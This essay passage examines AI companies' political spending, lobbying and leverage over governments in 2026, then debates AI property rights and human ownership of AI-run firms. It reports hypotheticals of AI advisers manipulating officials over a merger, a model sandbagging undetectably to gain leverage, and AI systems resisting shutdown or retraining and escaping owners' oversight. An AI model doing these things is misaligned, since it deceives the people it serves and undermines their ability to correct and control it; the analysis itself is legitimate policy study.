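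AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The groups also spent against each other. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and that the company has given millions more to a related nonprofit on condition that the money isn't used in elections.

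Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, whom Leading the Future tried to defeat when he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not get a friendlier candidate.

| Race | AI-funded spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District (Democratic primary) | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Bores; Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
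| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre committee: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Flint lost |
| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
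| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |

The Alabama and Colorado figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The other figures come from Sataua, and trackers differ on some of them.

Party affiliation explains these results better than AI money does. Democrats won control of Congress that year, and five of the six Republicans in the table lost, regardless of which side of the AI debate had helped or opposed them. The November elections were also a small test of AI money's influence, because only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's calculation in late October.

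The money may even have hurt some of the candidates it was meant to help. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Elon Musk spent more than $200 million to elect Ken Paxton to the Senate in Texas. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, ran an advertisement in which he stood before a wall of televisions playing Musk's attacks on him, and won by about 10 points. Big donors had better prospects in California, where a ballot measure proposing a wealth tax was trailing the morning after the election.

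Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The companies could easily afford to try again. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter, so all the AI committees' spending on Congress equaled about ten hours of its revenue. But if extra advertising changes few votes, a hundred times as much advertising may not change a hundred times as many votes.

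### Lobbying

Some estimates of the return on lobbying are very high. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures* (2009), studied a 2004 tax break on profits that American companies brought home from abroad. Companies that had lobbied for it saved $220 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. But this estimate credits lobbying with the whole tax break, as if Congress would never have passed it otherwise.

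In *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016), Karam Kang estimated how much lobbying changed a bill's chance of passing. The effect was very small, yet the average return was over 130% because so much money was at stake. If a law is worth $5 billion to a company, and $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.05 percentage points, that lobbying is worth $2.5 million on average.

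Personal connections matter too. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Money is less reliable when well-organised groups openly oppose each other. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relation between a side's resources and its success. Policy usually stayed the same, which benefits an industry that wants to stay unregulated.

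Lobbying by AI companies is growing fast from a low base. Eleven large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Six of the companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, about two for every three members of Congress. Anthropic spent $1.6 million in the first quarter and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI spent $1.2 million. Meta still spends much more, with $5.9 million in the third quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

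*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), put third-quarter lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter. That implies $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be combined. Public First's spending shows that some of the money supports regulation, contrary to what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group, told POGO: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The companies that favour regulation, though, also have their own ideas about what it should require.

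Nvidia raised its lobbying budget sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million, and the government reversed its ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Nobody has shown that the lobbying caused the reversal, and the November 2026 chip rule tightened controls again. But the incentive to lobby will probably grow. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the industry's huge investments have increased its interest in capturing its regulators. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, and a law that cut its sales could leave it unable to pay.

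Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, agrees with Bell and Korinek that wealth and political power reinforce each other. He suggests that AI would have done much less damage in 1950s America, which had steeply progressive taxes and strict antitrust enforcement. The 2004 tax break fits this loop between wealth and power better than the 2026 elections do.

Pepper Culpepper compared how four countries regulated corporate takeovers and argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies tend to get their way in politics when few people are watching. An AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress is a recent example of how public attention can change a company's plans. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. It would have required no licence for the outside evaluators who check AI models, let the government block a model only by showing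 a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Lobbying hasn't kept investigators away either. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*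 (2026). The agency could do all this under existing law. A subpoena is not a penalty, but Anthropic has said the investigation could be expensive and force changes to its models.

### Media ownership

Fox News reached some American towns before others, largely because of which cable companies served them. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used this difference in timing and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in towns where it was available. By their estimate, this small effect was large enough to have decided Florida and therefore the presidency.

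Owners can change what their outlets report. When the Sinclair group bought a set of local television stations in 2017, the stations moved to the right, covered more national and less local politics, and lost a few viewers, according to *Local News and National Politics* (2019) by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain. Newspapers seem to follow their readers more than their owners. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010) that papers matched the politics of their local readers, and that ownership explained little beyond that.

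A company with a popular chatbot has something like a media outlet, but a slant would be harder to spot than in a newspaper, which anyone can read, because each conversation with a chatbot is private and different. Users could switch to a rival, as newspaper readers do, but they would have to notice the slant first.

### The threat to invest elsewhere

A company that can build anywhere can ask governments to compete for it, and governments often pay more than they need to. Timothy Bartik reviewed studies of American tax breaks and subsidies for companies in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* (2018), and concluded that they changed between 2% and 25% of the decisions they were meant to influence. In the other cases, companies would have made the same decision without the money. In 2019 Amazon dropped plans for a large New York campus after local opposition to roughly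 $3 billion of incentives, then expanded its offices in the city anyway. Threatening to leave is therefore an effective way for companies to get subsidies, even when they would have stayed without them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's current direction, argued in 2025 that AI companies were using subsidies and public contracts to protect themselves in case their products weren't profitable. Many voters have since decided they don't want the investment. On 3 November 2026 they sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

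A carmaker can threaten to move thousands of jobs to another state, but a finished data centre employs few people, so a town that turns one away gives up mainly tax revenue. The developer may find another town or country, and a state government could overrule local votes. Still, a company that needs land and a grid connection soon has little leverage over the people who control them. It has even less once it has built, because it can move the chips but not the building or the power lines. Threats to leave are more serious against taxes on capital in general, which owners can avoid by investing abroad.

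### Suppliers the state cannot replace

A supplier's leverage over a government depends on how long the government would take to replace it. Suppose a tax agency relies on digital workers whose output is worth $10 million a day. If switching to a rival's model took 30 days, a cut-off would cost the agency up to $300 million. If switching took two years, it would cost up to $7.3 billion, and the supplier could demand a great deal in return for continuing the service.

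Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how government dependence on an AI company works when the company has rivals. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk.

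The military already used Anthropic's model on classified networks, and Anthropic could withhold it. Losing the government contract was a smaller threat to Anthropic than the label, since by the third quarter the company was taking in $200 million about every 26 hours. The label would stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a similar designation under another law.

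Neither side had clearly won by then. Anthropic had kept its restrictions but lost much of its government business. The Pentagon still had access to AI because OpenAI had announced an agreement with it on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI said its terms contained similar limits, so the Pentagon may have gained less than it first appeared.

SpaceX's government contracts survived a public quarrel between Elon Musk and President Trump, mainly because nobody else could do the work. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk answered that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA couldn't do without most of them, according to The Wall Street Journal.

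A supplier might also gain influence without threatening anyone. Hadshar imagines a future in which one AI company supplies the advisers, data analysis and security systems of the council that oversees AI. When the president proposes blocking the company's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the proposal fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers, made by the two merging companies, are told that the merger is good for the country. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, and at present officials could get a second opinion from a competitor's model.

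A government can keep that option by buying from several companies, holding its own copies of its data, and regularly practising a switch from one model to another. An open-weight model on government computers would also give it a backup. These precautions cost money every year and look wasteful until there is a dispute. They would also be much harder to arrange after an agency had replaced most of its staff, because few remaining people would know how to do the work while the government looked for another supplier.

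## Whether human owners would keep what digital workers earn

A company that lets digital workers run its business comes to depend on them, much as a tax agency can come to depend on its AI supplier. Its shareholders still legally own everything, but if the workers make nearly all the decisions, the shareholders may struggle to find out where the money goes. If the law ever let digital workers own property, the shareholders would also have to compete with them for it.

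### Living on capital

In his chapter on a world of many competing AI systems, Bostrom is hopeful about people who own capital. Their investments would make them very rich even if their wages were tiny. People who owned nothing might live on charity or on a small share of other people's wealth.

He also described a bleaker version, in which most people are "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings" and can't afford the anti-ageing medicine that others use. *Superintelligence 18*, the reading group's notes on this passage, calls that unlikely because, if capital earns so much, people who own some will do well unless somebody steals it or tricks them out of it.

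Sharing income could cause this kind of poverty if the number of recipients grew faster than the income. Suppose a public fund pays an equal share to everyone, including digital minds, which already make up nearly all the recipients. If the fund's income grows by 50% a year while the number of digital minds doubles, each share shrinks by about a quarter a year. After ten years, it is about 6% of its original size. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a society could avoid this by requiring whoever creates a new mind to provide for it.

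### Owners who run nothing

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that people would lose control of the economy even if they started out owning all of it and everyone obeyed the law. It cites the landed aristocracy as a precedent. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics before the Industrial Revolution, but mattered far less afterwards.

Aristocrats owned farmland, while most of the new wealth came from factories, mines and railways. Today's investors could try to avoid that mistake by buying a little of everything, but they would still miss private companies whose founders won't sell. They also can't capture all the profit of the companies they do finance. Nobody knows how much a new kind of business will earn, so investors agree on a rough split, and whoever runs the business keeps part of the profit. If AI systems ran it and could hold money,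 they could keep that part and invest it.

AI managers would also be hard for owners to oversee. A shareholder with a tiny stake in a thousand companies can't follow what happens inside any of them, and AI managers might work faster, know more and coordinate better than human ones. The essay predicts that owners will lose practical control long before they lose most of the wealth. It doesn't predict poverty, because people could live far better than today even as their share of the economy shrank toward zero.

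How fast that share shrank would depend on how much leaked to AI systems. Suppose they receive a fixed fraction of the new wealth that human-owned capital produces and keep everything their own capital produces. If people start out owning everything, then after the economy has doubled n times

human share of wealth = (1 − leak / 2)ⁿ

With a leak of 1%, the human share would take 138 doublings to fall to half. With a leak of 50%, it would fall to a tenth after eight doublings. In the essay's view, established owners have usually kept less than half of the value created in periods of rapid change. But the rest went to other people, such as inventors and factory owners.

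*Paul Christiano machine intelligence and capital* suggests that this kind of leak could stop. Someone who owns 1% of the world's resources would own about 1% of its machine minds and receive 1% of what they earned. If new machines shared their owners' aims, that share could last indefinitely. The two arguments differ mainly on whether AI systems would work for their owners or for themselves.

Owners who ran nothing have had mixed fortunes. A commenter on the essay doubted the comparison with aristocrats and asked what typically happened to them. William Rubinstein found in *Men of Property* (1981) that landowners made up more than half of Britain's wealthiest men until about 1880, a century after factories began to spread. Cheap American grain then cut their rents, and inheritance taxes rose. Families with land under growing cities did better, and the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair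 and Belgravia in London, are still among the richest in Britain.

Many landlords in eighteenth-century Ireland let their estates on long leases to middlemen, who sublet the land at higher rents as prices rose and kept the difference. But when the leases ran out, the landlords could take the land back. They permanently lost most of it only after their tenants had organised and won political support, and the British government lent the tenants money to buy it.

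The Merovingian kings of the Franks had no such protection. Their chief stewards, the mayors of the palace, gradually took over running the kingdom. In 751 one of them, Pippin, deposed the king and took the crown.

Shareholders who don't control a company have sometimes shared in its profits and sometimes lost them to the people running it. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means estimated that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no shareholder owned enough to challenge them. American shareholders still earned good returns over the following decades. But in Russia in the 1990s, insiders often sold a company's output cheaply to firms they owned, and outside shareholders got very little. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova describe this in *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*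 (2000).

American shareholders did better largely because they had courts, audited accounts and the possibility of a takeover. Owners of digital workers would need similar protections, run by people or systems that their AI managers didn't control. If copies of one model ran the company, audited its accounts and advised the judge, the owners would be in much the same position as the Merovingian kings. They would also need a government willing to defend people who contributed nothing, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this willingness would last.

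### Workers that an employer can copy

Even if owners lost control, the digital workers would not necessarily get rich. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines that emulated human minds, or "ems", have taken over most jobs. An employer can train one em and copy it a million times, and the economy may double every few weeks. Yet according to an extract on Econlib, wages fall to nearly the full cost of the computers the ems run on, as long as enough ems are willing to copy themselves and they don't organise to avoid competing with each other. Talent hardly raises their pay, because copying makes even the best workers plentiful.

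According to a post on Econlib, Hanson and a fellow economist agreed that the few remaining humans might live well while a much larger number of machines earned only enough to keep running.

Suppose the best em accountant does work worth $500 a day and costs $20 a day to run. If she asks for $300, her employer can offer the job to one of her copies for $20, or might restart a copy saved before she thought of asking. She has little bargaining power because she is one of a million identical accountants and can withhold only her own work.

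The best accountant would earn more if she and her copies formed a clan whose members refused to undercut each other. Suppose her work is worth $500 a day, and the next-best accountant does work worth $400 for $20. An employer would gain $380 a day by hiring him, so the clan can charge up to $120 a day for each member, or $100 more than a member costs to run. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, suggests that a clan could enforce this by paying for its members' training in return for a fraction of their wages. A copy that owed the clan a fifth of its wage would need at least $25 a day to cover its $20 running cost. But if a second clan had an equally good accountant, competition would push pay down to about what ems cost to run and train.

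Bayesian Investor's 2016 review of *The Age of Em* raises the question of whether em wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence. If there were a billion ems that each cost $20 a day, a 1% margin would give them $73 billion a year to save or spend as they liked, and a 50% margin would give them $3.65 trillion.

Employers would also choose whom to copy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expected them to pick humble workaholics with little personal life, who would presumably be the least likely to form a union.

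Companies that run AI models already control how the models are copied and trained, so they have the bargaining power that a clan of ems would have. A model could gain some bargaining power only by working below its ability in ways the company couldn't detect or train away.

### Letting AI systems own property

Under current law, AI systems are property and own nothing, and what they earn belongs to the people and companies that own or use them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this is dangerous once AI systems have goals of their own. An owner will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from the owner's, which gives the system a reason to resist and each side a reason to attack first.

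They illustrate the problem with a game. If neither side attacks, both get 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, both get 1,000. Each side scores more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if neither had.

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harmed them. People could then offer an AI system computing time in return for a cancer cure. In the game, each trade gives each side only 3 points, but after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would work less well on its own, because it would benefit the AI system only at people's expense, so people would be tempted to take it away.

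The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say impatience would in general just mean that more trades were needed, but if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the two sides than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 points, less than an attack is worth. For peace to last, trades would have to be frequent, or valuable compared with what an attack could win. Each side would also have to expect peace from the other, because attacking is still the best response to an attack.

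People would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage here and, like Smith, accept that it fails if people and machines need the same scarce resource. It would also fail if an AI system were so powerful that it could defeat people with almost no losses. A speaker at the Hoover Institution used the decline of the horse to argue that neither trade nor competition between AI systems is likely to protect people.

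In AXRP's podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems might respect the property of people who did no work and lived on their investments, because taking it could disrupt capital markets that the AI systems also used.

Some history supports this argument. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized merchants' assets, their foreign creditors couldn't recover their loans, and other merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal. But after Henry VIII took the English monasteries' land in the 1530s and sold much of it, the market in land became busier. AI systems might likewise be able to take people's property without making one another's property seem less secure.

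### Incentives to produce

Goldstein and Salib also think that AI systems would produce more if they could keep some of what they earned. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, they say AI systems that own nothing are like serfs, who had little reason to work hard or invent anything. They cite research finding that abolishing serfdom raised Russia's total output by nearly 18%. They add that companies keep AI systems out of some of the most valuable jobs. OpenAI, for example, probably wouldn't let its best model do research for Anthropic.

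The comparison with serfs is weak for today's models, because a developer can train a model to work hard without paying it. It would be stronger for systems that had their own goals and could hide how hard they were working. The point about jobs doesn't depend on the model's motives, but a developer could solve that problem by renting its model to anyone who paid enough.

Goldstein and Salib suggest that developers could receive a share of their AI systems' earnings, so that developers would still have a reason to build them. They also accept that AI systems might consume much of what the economy produces. If the systems consumed half, people would be better off once total output was more than double what it would have been without AI rights. That would take about 37 years if AI rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year. If the AI systems' share kept rising, people might never be better off.

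### Whether AI systems would own nearly everything

In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own all property. The reply was that this depends partly on whether people still have an advantage in producing something, and that work which is hard to automate can take a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

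This reply leaves out saving. An AI system doesn't need to retire or feed a family, so it could reinvest almost everything. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of the world's wealth and increase it by 20% a year, while people increase theirs by 10%. After 53 years, the AI systems own half of the world's wealth. People are about 150 times as rich as before, but they can buy only about half as much of anything in fixed supply, such as land. In an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek warns that competition for scarce resources could eventually push most people below subsistence, and that an economy run by and for machines wouldn't need humans.

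Goldstein and Salib would deal with this inequality through taxes and redistribution. The tax would have to be high enough to support people but low enough that AI systems would still gain more from trading than from fighting. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves without oversight, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private. They take no firm position on whether AI systems should be able to vote. A commenter on *Superintelligence 17* noted that if digital minds could vote, anyone with enough money could create more voters.

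### Which AI system owns what

Property rights would also require courts to tell one AI system from another. Fining one copy of a model may deter nothing if another copy with the same goals keeps the profits. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes tracing each action to a responsible human from identifying which collections of copies and models share the same goals, so that the law can punish or reward each collection as a unit.

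One proposal is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and the public could look up its owners. An AI manager would hold a digital key that let it act for the company, and it could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100. Since the manager would need the company's money and compute for its own goals, it would have a reason to keep out systems that might misuse them.

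An A-corp's profits would still belong to its human owners, who could take them as dividends or close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful AI managers use some of the money for their own purposes. The owners would then have managers they couldn't easily check, like the shareholders described in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*.

Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that A-corps would help AI systems take over the economy. They reply that the profits of automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies. People could also vote to tax A-corps, keep them out of critical industries or license them to grow only if they behaved well. These measures would work only if elections still decided policy when A-corps held much of the wealth.

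A government could also dissolve an A-corp, as it can any company. It can't cancel a human being's personhood, as Alexander and Simon (2026) explain in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*. Several critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, fear that AI rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon reply that even if some future AI system had a human-like right to exist, American law would allow a shutdown that saved the system for a later restart. They don't think today's systems qualify for such a right.

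Another objection is that legal personhood could make it harder to hold people responsible for what AI systems do. A-corps would partly address this, since each would have a human owner whom the authorities could identify. But Arbel and colleagues would normally limit what that owner could lose. Someone who put $10,000 into an A-corp that did $1 million of damage would usually lose only the $10,000, unless a court found them personally at fault.
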